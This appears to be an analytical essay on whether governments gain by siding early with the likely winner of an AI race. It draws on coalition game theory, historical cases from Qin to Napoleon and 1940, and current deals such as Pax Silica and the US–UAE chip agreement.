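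In a hypothetical convention with nine votes, five are enough to win. Candidate A has three, B has two, and four delegates are uncommitted. A's bloc casts the deciding vote in 40 per cent of all possible voting orders, B's in 20 per cent, and each uncommitted delegate in 10 per cent. If one uncommitted delegate joins A, A's figure rises by 20 points to 60 per cent, and that gain is twice what the delegate had alone. Joining B would add only 10 points, the same as the delegate had alone, so A's one-vote lead is enough to make it the better choice.

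The calculation depends on a fixed number of votes, a known number needed to win, and a bloc that shares its added power with the newcomer. Nobody knows how many chips or power stations it takes to win an AI race, so a joiner can't tell whether its contribution would be decisive. A country that controls something every developer needs, such as the most advanced chipmaking equipment, comes closest to Straffin's delegate with the deciding vote.

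Later joiners usually have less to offer. William Riker's *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) makes this the basis of a "size principle", which holds that coalitions should grow just large enough to win and then stop. Suppose that nine states are competing, five are enough to win, and every loser forfeits 10 to the winners. Five winners would get 8 each, and six would get only 5 each. If all nine joined the same side, there would be no losers and so nothing to share. *The presidential election game* (2008), a review of a book by Steven Brams in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, reports that Brams's models show a coalition can also become too big because unhappy members are likely to defect.

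Riker assumed that winners can gain only what losers lose, that members can bargain freely over the division, and that everyone knows how much support is enough. When the amount is uncertain, he expected leaders to recruit more members than they need, as insurance. That exception seems to fit AI better than the rule does. A patron that doesn't know how much help it needs to reach superintelligence has good reason to keep recruiting, even if each new member reduces the others' shares. The gains from AI might also come mostly from new wealth instead of from the losers, and then a larger coalition wouldn't necessarily leave its members poorer.

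*In the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1999) models alliances among states that may have to fight. When one state attacks another, a third can side with the attacker, side with the target, or wait. Joining the stronger side improves the third state's chance of being among the winners but leaves it with a more powerful partner when they divide the gains. Powell found no general tendency to balance against the stronger side, and waiting or joining the stronger side often served the third state better.

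Suppose that the attacker has 5 units of power, the target 3 and the third state 2. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total power, and the winners divide the prize in proportion to their power. If the third state joins the attacker, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and would take two sevenths of the prize. If it joins the target, it has a 50 per cent chance and would take two fifths. Its expected gain is 20 per cent of the prize either way, because the smaller share on the stronger side cancels out the better odds.

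In an AI race, the division could be far more unequal. Once a partner had superintelligence, the third state's 2 units might count for almost nothing, whichever side it had joined. If the winners then divide the gains according to power, a joiner can expect very little unless it collects its reward beforehand or can hold the winner to a promise.

### Hiding, waiting and payment in advance

Some joiners have received their reward in advance. Savic and Shirkey give the example of Bulgaria in the First World War in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*. The Ottoman Empire ceded Bulgaria some territory to bring it in on the side of the Central Powers, and Bulgaria kept a small part of it even after they lost. Thailand, South Korea and the Philippines joined the American war effort in Vietnam largely for economic and military aid that did not depend on the war's outcome. In the worked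 example, a lone state offered only 6 would join if it could count on 3 instead of 1 when A lost. But the less the reward depends on who wins, the more the arrangement looks like an ordinary sale.

Savic and Shirkey use formal models of balancing to explain what states do when they decide not to balance. Such a state can bandwagon or hide, which means recognising a threat and deliberately doing nothing about it. Joining the challenger becomes more attractive as the promised spoils grow larger and more believable, and as the opposing coalition looks weaker. A more ambitious challenger also attracts more joiners, because a bigger upheaval leaves more spoils to distribute, but a challenger with nearly unlimited aims frightens even its friends.

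Supporters can expect the smallest rewards from very weak patrons, who can't deliver them, and from very strong ones, who don't need the help. A country that wants something in return for supporting an AI leader would therefore get the most while the leader is ahead but its lead is not yet secure. Fiammenghi's account of when a rising power pays subsidies supports the same conclusion.

Savic and Shirkey think uncertainty about relative strength causes states more trouble than any other kind of uncertainty. A government that can't read a rival's intentions can still prepare for the worst, but it needs to know the rival's strength to tell how much preparation is enough. Small states can do little to change the balance of power, so their decision about whether to join the expected winner depends heavily on whether they think larger states will resist it. Uncertainty about strength is likely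 to be a worse problem in AI, because a foreign government usually can't inspect a laboratory's unreleased models.

They also argue that membership of international organisations makes bandwagoning less appealing, because members can coordinate and each gets some assurance that it won't be alone in resisting or in missing out on the spoils. In the version of the worked example with a reward of 6, where the outcome depends on what states expect of one another, that assurance might be enough to keep all five neutral. But a state that relies on the challenger for trade, investment or aid, and has no good substitute, is more likely to join it.

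A state can also put off the decision. *The Strategic Disadvantage of Voting Early* (Dekel and Piccione, 2012) models an election in which people choose when to vote, and late voters can take account of which candidates are still viable. Poland similarly waited in 1938. According to Savic and Shirkey, its foreign minister, Józef Beck, was willing to fight Germany alongside Britain and France if they defended Czechoslovakia. He sent Prague an ultimatum demanding territory only after Britain and France had given in to Hitler. More generally, Savic and Shirkey find that states are more tempted to postpone balancing than to leave it to others.

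Whether a state gains by waiting depends on how the winner treats latecomers. Suppose a state in the worked example can wait until A has won and then join for a late reward, while keeping its 4 if A loses. If the other four states stay out, waiting is better than joining early only when the late reward is more than about 7.6, or roughly three quarters of the early one. A patron can therefore encourage states to join early by giving latecomers a much smaller reward.

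Real governments may not be able to make all these calculations. Güner's *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Balancing and Bandwagoning in Unipolar Systems* assumes instead that states learn by trial and error, comparing their resources with those of others and gradually copying whatever seems to work. A state that joins the sole superpower gains protection and technology, but it gives up some freedom of action and helps pay for the superpower's interventions. Depending on the size of these gains and losses, all states end up joining, all build up their own strength against the superpower, or some do each. States can even end up joining a malign superpower or balancing against a benign one. But in this model the superpower already exists, and states take a long time to learn. Governments that expect the AI race to end within a few years would have little opportunity to learn from each other's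 mistakes.

An AI race, unlike a nominating convention or most wars, may never produce a winner. To allow for this in the worked example, suppose that a joiner ends up with 3 if no decisive winner emerges, compared with 4 for a neutral state, because the joiner has given up some independence. A lone state should then join only if it thinks the chance of a decisive winner is above about 37 per cent. A government that expects rivals to keep copying each other's advances would reject A's offer of 10, but one that expects an intelligence explosion would accept it.

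## What happened to those who joined rising powers in the past?

A government considering joining the likely winner in AI might ask whether states that joined rising powers in the past usually benefited. Scholars disagree about how often states have done this, and the best-known examples had very different outcomes.

### How common was joining?

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, where France and Germany each tried to dominate the continent and failed. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory with eight case studies of older or non-European systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, China's Warring States, Rome during its rise, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate, although the theory predicts that power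 will normally stay divided among two or more great states.

The result depends partly on how the study classified cases. A system counted as hierarchical once a single state dominated most of it, even if some neighbours stayed outside, as the Parthians stayed outside Rome's empire. A state counted as balancing only if it acted to check the power that might take over the whole system. If it allied with that power against a local rival, it counted as bandwagoning, however much it feared the rival.

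Kaufman and colleagues' evidence shows that balancing often fails, but states that fail to balance may not join the winner either. They describe several other routes to domination. Governments leave resistance to others or misjudge which ambitious power is the most dangerous, and a conqueror with good administrators can use each conquest to gain more soldiers and taxes. One state could therefore take over a whole system even if no other state joined it willingly.

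The result of such a count also depends on when it ends. In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, Wilkinson classified the power structure of the ancient Near East at ten-year intervals into seven types, from no great powers to a universal empire. Egypt, the Hittites and Assyria each seemed close to taking over the system at some point in those eight centuries, but none did. The most common structures were several great powers, or one superpower that the others did not generally follow. But Wilkinson's end date of 700 BC was arbitrary, and Assyria conquered Egypt about thirty years later.

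After reviewing four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon wrote in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) that he thought the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory could not survive the books' combined evidence. A weaker version might survive if it claimed only that states feel pressure to balance, not that a balance will result.

Motin, in *Bandwagoning in International Relations*, finds that states in contemporary Asia and Europe have rarely bandwagoned with China or Russia. Haym's *Review* (2024) of the book lists the seven cases Motin examines: Armenia, Belarus, Cambodia, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan and Serbia. Motin explains their choices by how much harm China or Russia could do them, whether they already had a conflict with a third country, and how much support they had from the United States. Some aligned completely, while others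 made concessions to survive or to profit. He thinks countries such as Belarus and Myanmar would probably move away from their patrons if the United States stopped pressing them to change their regimes.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Kaufman and colleagues ask whether whole systems ended up balanced, while Motin asks what individual small states did. Motin's study also starts in 2008, so every country in it that feared China or Russia could at least hope for American help. Most ancient states had no equivalent. Haym objects to the late start because it leaves out the 1990s, when a nuclear agreement with Washington changed North Korea's foreign relations, and North Korea is the case that fits Motin's theory worst.

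The definitions differ even more. Motin counts states that accommodate a threatening power, so Japan's alliance with the United States does not qualify, because Japan regards China as the threat. Kaufman and colleagues, writing about ancient states, count those that ally with the strongest power against a local rival. By that rule Japan is bandwagoning, and so is much of Europe. The wider definition is more useful for AI because many of the countries best placed to help an American frontrunner do not fear the United States.

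Two states can also turn on the same victim without one joining the other. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin studies three premodern systems of three great powers each, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD. He argues that when one of the three powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. The slower of the two is competing for the spoils, even though it might look like a follower.

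### Qin and its neighbours

In the fourth century BC, seven large states competed for control of China. Qin, in the far west, was not the strongest of them, but by 221 BC it had conquered the other six. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui asks why they failed to stop it.

From 356 BC, Qin reorganised itself for war. It replaced nobles with appointed officials, conscripted all its men, gave them land and taxed away almost everything above subsistence. Qin had started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers in the previous three centuries, but it started 51 of the next 95. Other states responded with an alliance only eight times. Three of those alliances beat Qin, though never decisively.

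The six often wanted one another's land more than they wanted to stop Qin. They fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin encouraged this with bribes and promises. In 312 BC, Chu and Qi were allies, and each was stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted but received only 6 *li*. Chu's furious king launched two badly planned attacks on Qin and lost both. By the end of the war, he had lost 600 *li* of territory and two cities.

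Zhao made a similar bargain in 279 BC, when it agreed to a peace that let Qin invade Chu without fear of an attack from behind, although Qin was by then obviously the main danger. Qin seized the western half of Chu, and seventeen years later it attacked Zhao. When two years of fighting brought no victory, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to get a capable commander dismissed, and then crushed Zhao's army. Han and Wei handed over territory piece by piece without fighting, until each was the size of a single prefecture.

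Not all of this was bandwagoning in the full sense. Chu offered only neutrality, and Han and Wei were appeasing an enemy they could no longer resist. Still, each state gave Qin something it needed at the time, such as land or safety from a second front, in return for a reward or a reprieve. Qin conquered all four between 230 and 223 BC. Qi, which had withdrawn from the contest after an earlier defeat, lasted until 221.

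Resisting Qin might not have saved these states either. The philosopher Han Fei, who saw the last decades of the contest, thought that states which submitted to Qin would "find their territory pared down until nothing is left", but that those which kept rescuing weak neighbours would wear out their own armies. Hui is less fatalistic, and points out that as late as 247 BC an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials at Wei's court to spread a rumour that the commander, a Wei general, wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

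Qin could cheat its partners with little risk because it needed them only to stay out of the way. For its final invasion of Chu, it raised 600,000 troops from its own population. Hui argues that a state that can do this doesn't need to share the spoils and has little to fear if its followers desert.

### Napoleon's German allies

Napoleon also assembled about 600,000 troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, but Hui notes that his allies supplied half of them. The states that joined him therefore had bargaining power that those joining Qin never had.

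Many of those allied troops came from the Confederation of the Rhine, a league of German states under French protection that sixteen princes founded in July 1806. The larger members had fought on Napoleon's side against Austria the year before, and he rewarded them with land and titles. Bavaria received the Tyrol from Austria. The rulers of Bavaria and Württemberg became kings, and Baden's became a grand duke. The Confederation's founding treaty also let its members absorb many small lordships in and around their territories. In return, they left the Holy Roman Empire, which collapsed within weeks, and promised 63,000 soldiers for France's wars on the continent.

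Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, denies that Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg were bandwagoning. He argues that they came under French influence because Napoleon had beaten Austria, and that their rulers collaborated because they had to. By his count, five of seven states fought France before giving in. This describes Austria, Prussia and Russia well, since all three submitted only after crushing defeats. It describes Bavaria less well, because Bavaria signed a secret alliance with France in August 1805, more than three months before Napoleon won the war's decisive battle at Austerlitz. Its ruler was certainly frightened, because Austria and France were both pressing him to take their side, but he chose the one he thought would win and could offer him more land.

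Whiteneck is more persuasive about when a state could turn against France. He ranks the possible outcomes for a continental state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If France threatens to punish the state and Britain gives no active help, joining an alliance against France ranks 1 and staying out ranks 2. If Britain instead provides money, ships and troops, joining rises to 4 and staying out falls to 1. These rankings are Whiteneck's own reading of the period. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, whose work he is answering, put more weight on the rewards Napoleon offered to states that stayed out.

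The German princes left Napoleon when they had another side to join. Bavaria lost most of the army it had sent to Russia. In October 1813, about a week before Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig, it changed sides in return for an Austrian promise to respect its sovereignty. It later had to give back the Tyrol, but it received other land and remained a kingdom. Württemberg and Baden changed sides within weeks and also kept most of their gains. The king of Saxony stayed with Napoleon until the battle was lost, and the victors made him give more than half of his territory to Prussia.

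Napoleon did much to create the coalition that these princes joined. Schweller points out that Napoleon and Hitler both built the coalitions that beat them by attacking their own partners. Spain was France's ally when Napoleon removed its royal family in 1808. Russia became his partner in 1807, but the partnership had broken down by the time he invaded. Napoleon also annexed Oldenburg, a member of the Confederation whose ruling family had close ties to the tsar. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a pact with it. Schweller also quotes Lazare Carnot, who helped run France's war effort in the 1790s and feared that conquest on a grand scale would only "prepare an interminable war".

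Hui considers this kind of betrayal close to unavoidable. A ruler who wants to control an entire system, not just rank first in it, must eventually attack followers and neutrals, and can choose only when to attack each one. Qin weakened its neighbours over a century before conquering them one at a time, whereas Napoleon invaded Russia while still at war in Spain. If Hui is right, some states that join such a ruler can expect at most to be attacked later than others.

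### Italy and Japan in 1940

Mussolini signed a military alliance with Germany in May 1939 but kept Italy out of the war that began that September. He brought Italy in on 10 June 1940, four days before German troops marched into Paris. He expected the war to end soon and reportedly told the head of his armed forces that he needed a few thousand dead so that Italy could sit at the peace conference.

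Italy's late entry into the war was what Schweller calls piling on, and it gained Italy very little. The Italian offensive in the Alps began after France had asked Germany for terms, and it hardly advanced. Mussolini had hoped for Nice, Corsica and Tunisia, but he got the town of Menton and some mountain villages. Hitler preferred to give France mild terms so that its fleet and colonies would not go over to Britain, because at that point France could affect the rest of the war more than Italy could.

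Britain fought on, and Italy needed German help to rescue its campaigns in Greece and North Africa. Leaving the alliance did Italy as much harm as joining it. When Italy surrendered to the Allies in September 1943, the German army occupied much of the country, which became a battlefield for the next year and a half.

Germany's victories also left the French and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia almost undefended. The slogan "Don't miss the bus" spread in Japan that summer. Japan's leaders wanted the region's oil, rubber and tin, and they worried that a victorious Germany might claim the colonies for itself. In September 1940 they sent troops into northern Indochina and signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. Germany and Italy recognised Japan's leadership in "Greater East Asia", where Germany had no territory to give up. In return, Japan promised to help them if a country not yet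 in the war attacked them. All three governments had the United States in mind and hoped the pact would keep it out of the war.

The bargain had the opposite effect. The United States responded to the advance into Indochina by banning exports of scrap iron and steel to Japan, and in 1941, after Japanese troops moved further south, it also cut off oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. Japan had bet on a German victory, but its attack helped bring the United States into the war against Germany, which made that victory impossible. By 1945 Japan had lost its whole empire.

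Francisco Franco of Spain nearly bet on a German victory too. In June 1940 he offered to enter the war, but he wanted French Morocco and other territory in return, along with food and weapons. When they met that October, Hitler would not commit to these terms. Franco sent volunteers to fight the Soviet Union but never formally entered the war, and he ruled Spain until 1975. He was cautious partly because Spain was exhausted after its civil war, but his demand for a firm promise in advance also protected him from the choice that ruined Mussolini.

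### Tlaxcala and Cortés

The Tlaxcalans did better than most groups that joined a rising power. Their state in central Mexico had kept its independence from the Aztec empire, which surrounded it and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. Hernán Cortés arrived in September 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans fought him for about two weeks, failed to destroy his force, and then offered him an alliance against the Aztecs.

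The Tlaxcalans gave Cortés thousands of warriors, as well as porters and food. Their greatest service was sheltering the Spaniards in the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs had driven them out of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. The Tlaxcalans could probably have killed the survivors, and some of their leaders wanted to. Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them a share of the spoils, control of the nearby city of Cholula, and freedom from tribute. When Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, indigenous allies made up the great majority of the army that took it.

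Spain honoured only part of the bargain as the Tlaxcalans remembered it. They did not get Cholula, and they had to pay some tribute. But the Spanish crown kept Tlaxcala out of the hands of private Spanish masters, left much of its government to its own nobles, and gave it a coat of arms. Tlaxcalan leaders spent decades petitioning the crown for more. They still had something to offer, because the Spaniards kept using Tlaxcalans as soldiers and, from 1591, as settlers on the northern frontier. Epidemics of European diseases killed most of the indigenous population, whichever side people had taken.

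It is doubtful that the Tlaxcalans were bandwagoning. In 1519 the Aztecs were the dominant power in the region, so under the rule that Kaufman and colleagues use, an alliance against them was balancing. Kaufman and colleagues also explain that states often prefer a distant power to a nearby one that already threatens them, and that by opposing an old hegemon they may clear the way for a new one. The Tlaxcalans, who had held off the Aztec empire for generations, helped replace it with a Spanish empire they could not resist. A country that supports an American AI company out of fear of China could make the same mistake, as could one that supports a Chinese company out of fear of America.

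### Why some joiners did better than others

| Joiners | Did the patron still need them? | Could they leave? | Did the patron win? | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu, Zhao, Han and Wei | Only to stay out of the way | Yes, but other states gave little help | Yes | Qin conquered them |
| Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg | Yes, for soldiers | Yes, from 1813 | No | They kept most of their gains |
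| Italy and Japan | Italy very little, Japan to deter America | Italy only at the price of German occupation | No | They lost the war and their empires |
| Tlaxcala | Yes until 1521, less afterwards | Yes in 1520, hardly after 1521 | Yes | It kept limited self-government |

Picking the winner did not guarantee a good result. Anyone in Han or Wei who expected Qin to win was right, but both states still disappeared. Bavaria sided with Napoleon, who lost, yet it came out of the wars larger than it entered them. Napoleon valued its soldiers throughout, and by 1813 his enemies wanted them too, so Bavaria could demand something in return for changing sides.

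How well a patron treated its supporters seems to have depended more on its need for help than on its gratitude. Tlaxcala's position was strongest just after the Aztecs had beaten Cortés, when he might not have survived without its help. Savic and Shirkey's reasoning also suggests that very strong patrons have no reason to reward supporters. A developer of superintelligence would need help, as Napoleon did, if it still lacked chips or electricity, but not if it could supply all its own needs, as Qin could.

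Four famous cases cannot show how often joining a rising power benefits the state that joins. Each involves a patron bent on conquest, and historians write more about betrayals than about small states that followed a large one and lived quietly. Korea accepted the supremacy of Ming China, continued to govern itself, and received help from a Chinese army when Japan invaded in 1592. In the volume edited by Kaufman and colleagues, David Kang attributes East Asia's long stability partly to China's power and partly to trade and Chinese identity. If an AI leader wanted deference and commerce more than territory, its partners might fare more like Korea than like Chu.

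### Armies and forecasts

These joiners could all watch their patron fight before committing. Mussolini waited until the French army had collapsed. The Tlaxcalans had fought against Spanish horses and steel before they offered an alliance, and Bavaria's ministers had seen Napoleon beat Austria in two earlier wars. Even this evidence misled people. German victory looked close in June 1940, and Qin's neighbours paid too little attention to it for decades because Qi looked stronger.

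A government choosing an AI patron has much less evidence to judge by. It can compare companies' released models and count their data centres, but nobody has ever held a decisive strategic advantage in AI, so nobody knows what the lead-up to one looks like. The equivalent choice in ancient China would have been to join Qin in 356 BC because of its new laws, when it was still weaker than its main rivals and its final victory was 135 years away.

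Joiners could also learn from battlefield defeats when to leave. People in Germany knew by early 1813 that Napoleon had lost an army in Russia, and Bavaria had months to negotiate a change of sides. If an AI leader's best new model failed, or a rival secretly overtook it, the evidence might stay inside a laboratory, and the leader's partners could keep sending money and chips long after they had lost their reason to.

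## Are governments lining up behind the expected winner in AI?

A government that judged the AI race by spending alone would expect the United States to win. American private investment in AI approached $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford AI Index figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Chinese total leaves out much of the money the state directs, so the real gap is narrower. Even together, middle powers could not match American spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may spend a total of more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. When the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres that July, it hoped for a total of about €30 billion in public and private money.

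The contest looks closer when measured by models. Using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable American models from 2025, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. In January 2026 Trump said that America was leading China in AI "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true, because industry leaders and experts put Chinese models only a few months behind, although America has far more and better chips. Whether a government thinks there is a winner to join therefore depends partly on whether it compares the money behind each country's AI or the time gap between their models.

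### What Washington and Beijing offer

Trump has tried to make the outcome look settled. In July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that America was "substantially number one" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). His energy secretary, Chris Wright, had already said that the leading nation in AI "will be the military superpower" (New Kerala, 2026). Trump used the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September, when he was dismissing predictions of AI doom (Bolt, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, 2026).

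Much of this talk was meant for Americans. In the CNBC interview, Trump went on to argue for more power stations and as little regulation as possible. But foreign governments can hear it too. It presents one country as the obvious future winner, which a bandwagoner needs to believe, but it doesn't promise foreign supporters anything.

The United States makes offers to other governments through two programmes. For one of them, Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data storage to models and applications. This programme is mainly a sales campaign, though the order's stated aims include making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

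The second programme, Pax Silica, involves more than a purchase. It is an American-led group that tries to secure the supplies AI depends on, including minerals, energy and chips. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The group has since grown to 26 countries and the European Union, with Canada, Estonia and Taiwan as observers. Signatories say they will look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

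Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, but this is weak evidence of bandwagoning because signing requires little of a government. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but reports complaints that it is non-binding and unfocused. Some members, such as Paraguay and El Salvador, have little obvious influence over how fast anyone builds frontier AI.

A separate statement on AI, which 35 countries signed in June 2026, may matter more for the speed of the race. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Favourable laws are one way a country can help the United States if it sides with it, because American developers that face fewer rules abroad can sell their models there sooner. However, many governments want light regulation to help their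 own companies, so a signature alone doesn't show why a government signed.

In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to identify and protect the technologies and infrastructure behind "Super Intelligence" supply chains. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands did not sign, although the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

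Few governments had mentioned superintelligence in a joint declaration before this one, but the signatories seem to use the term loosely. One of their five proposed working groups would promote the adoption of "SI" across major economic sectors, which sounds like ordinary business software. The State Department also said that no country could secure the foundations of the new era alone. This implies that the United States depends on its partners, and a country that expected it to overpower everyone would have little reason to believe that.

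China made most of its offer in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and his government published an action plan for the global governance of AI. The plan stresses shared infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began work a year later with 29 founding members, according to Brookings.

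China's most useful offering is probably its free models, many of which are close to the frontier. Anyone can download one without joining an organisation or giving up American suppliers, so their popularity is weak evidence that users expect China to win. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is committed to racing to superintelligence yet. A government that joins the Chinese organisation may just want cheap technology and a voice in setting rules.

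### The United Arab Emirates

Of the countries discussed here, the United Arab Emirates has come closest to choosing a side. Its leading AI company, G42, once worked with both Chinese and American suppliers. Under pressure from Washington, it sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

The United States and the Emirates struck a larger bargain in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. They announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirates promised to bring their national-security rules closer to America's, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. That November, the Commerce Department approved the export to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000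 Nvidia GB300 chips.

The Emirates, which had money to buy chips and energy to run them, bargained for these terms and persuaded Washington to change its rules. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *The Awareness Gap* that the Trump administration scrapped this system because it stood in the way of an export deal with the Emirates. Leicht calls the Emirates' bargaining the only serious AI diplomacy by a middle power that was even partly public at the time.

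Chatham House, a British research institute, uses the term "alignment" for a country committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for access, security and better terms. Its model example is the United Arab Emirates, which it describes as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". It also notes that Emirati investment strengthens America's dominance.

Outside AI, the Emirates has avoided choosing between the United States and China. It joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in January 2024. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) observed, a few weeks after Trump's visit, that the Gulf states he was courting were also close to China and had little incentive to pick sides decisively. The Emirates has given up Chinese equipment where keeping it would have meant losing access to Nvidia's chips, but a buyer with no opinion about who will win might do the same.

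### Britain and India

In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. American technology companies promised £31 billion of investment in Britain, £22 billion of it from Microsoft. Britain offered a welcoming market, sites and electricity. The deal was not legally binding, and in December the United States suspended it in a dispute over wider trade barriers, including food-safety rules. Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration the same month.

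The suspension is some evidence against the idea that early support earns lasting favour. Britain was among the first to sign almost everything Washington proposed on AI, but this did not protect it in a dispute about food.

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for over $500 million. This ordinary commercial acquisition probably did more to speed up American AI than anything a British government has signed since, including both agreements. At the time people took the sale as a vote of confidence in British AI, but Chatham House now regards Britain's failure to keep the company as a major strategic loss.

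If any middle power has based its choices on a forecast of superintelligence, it may well be Britain, because Leicht considers it unusually aware of where AI progress could lead. But the published terms of the 2025 deal cover investment and joint research, which would also have appealed to a government that expected AI to bring only economic growth.

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said the two countries were saying "no to weaponised dependency" by signing (*As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, Lokmat Times, 2026). He meant reliance on a supplier that can threaten to cut off supplies. If India joined for the reason Helberg gave, it was mainly guarding against Chinese pressure, which is balancing rather than bandwagoning.

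Google promised about $15 billion for a data-centre hub in southern India in October 2025, before Pax Silica existed, so India did not gain this American money by signing the pact. By comparison, the Indian government had set aside about $1.25 billion over five years for its own national AI programme.

India gave up little in return. It remains a member of BRICS, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes India drawing closer to American defence and chip programmes while presenting itself as a leader of the developing world. When India chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023, it steered the discussion of AI away from security and towards development. Tran thinks India gains influence this way because other governments need someone who can translate between rival sets of rules. That role would be hard to keep if India simply followed the United States.

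### South Korea and others that deal with both

South Korea has more to lose from choosing a side than any of these countries. According to Tran, more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, South Korea's sales there of its most valuable memory chips fell sharply.

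South Korea's government complied with US export controls without breaking with China. It negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their factories in China. Tran compares the waivers to financial options, because they let the companies put off decisions worth billions of dollars until the future of the controls became clearer. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers. South Korea has meanwhile turned to building its own models, with help from a growth fund of 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion).

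South Korea's compliance with American export controls helps the United States keep its lead but reduces Korean companies' sales. Schweller might hesitate to call this bandwagoning, because he distinguishes states that join willingly from those that give in to pressure. South Korea was not entirely free to refuse, since American rules can apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad if it contains American technology.

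Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", countries with real technical ability that can deal with both superpowers without joining either side. Singapore has the easiest position of the three because it can adapt its strengths in data centres, cybersecurity and technical standards to new partners more cheaply than South Korea can move a chip factory. It signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations and, by Tran's account, still works selectively with China and the European Union.

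According to Chatham House, Japan also mixes suppliers, using American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for its government. Kazakhstan has gone further by joining both Pax Silica and China's cooperation organisation.

### Which mark is missing?

The table sets the four main cases against the three marks of bandwagoning.

| Country | Does it expect a decisive winner? | Does the reward depend on joining? | Does its help speed up AI? | Closest description |
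|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No clear public sign | Yes: chips in return for distance from China | Yes: money, energy and data centres | Bandwagoning, if the expectation is there |
| Britain | No clear public sign | Weakly: Washington suspended the deal over trade | Somewhat: sites, power and a market | Purchase from an old ally |
| India | No: it cultivates several partners | Hardly: Google's promise came first | Somewhat: sites and a large market | Hedging, with some balancing against China |
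| South Korea | No: it builds its own models and keeps factories in China | Partly: waivers from export controls | Yes: memory chips | Hedging under pressure |

None of the four clearly shows the first mark. This is weak evidence by itself, because a government that expected America to dominate the world would be unwise to say so while bargaining with it. Its deals might still reveal that belief. A country that expected America to control a superintelligence would presumably want some say over what the system did, or at least a promise about how the country itself would be treated. The published terms of these agreements contain neither. They cover chips, investment and export licences, which are all useful now.

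Like Bulgaria in the First World War, the United Arab Emirates also collects its reward in advance. It gets its chips whether or not the United States eventually wins, and its rulers would probably still want them even if they became convinced that the two superpowers would stay evenly matched for fifty years.

Chatham House's account of alignment differs from bandwagoning. It calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able to provide access", which doesn't require that superpower to win the race. An American AI industry that stayed a few months ahead for decades could supply the Emirates very well. The bet would fail if American politics turned against foreign customers, even if America later won the race. Chatham House therefore advises countries that align to put each side's obligations in writing and to keep enough technical staff to be able to leave.

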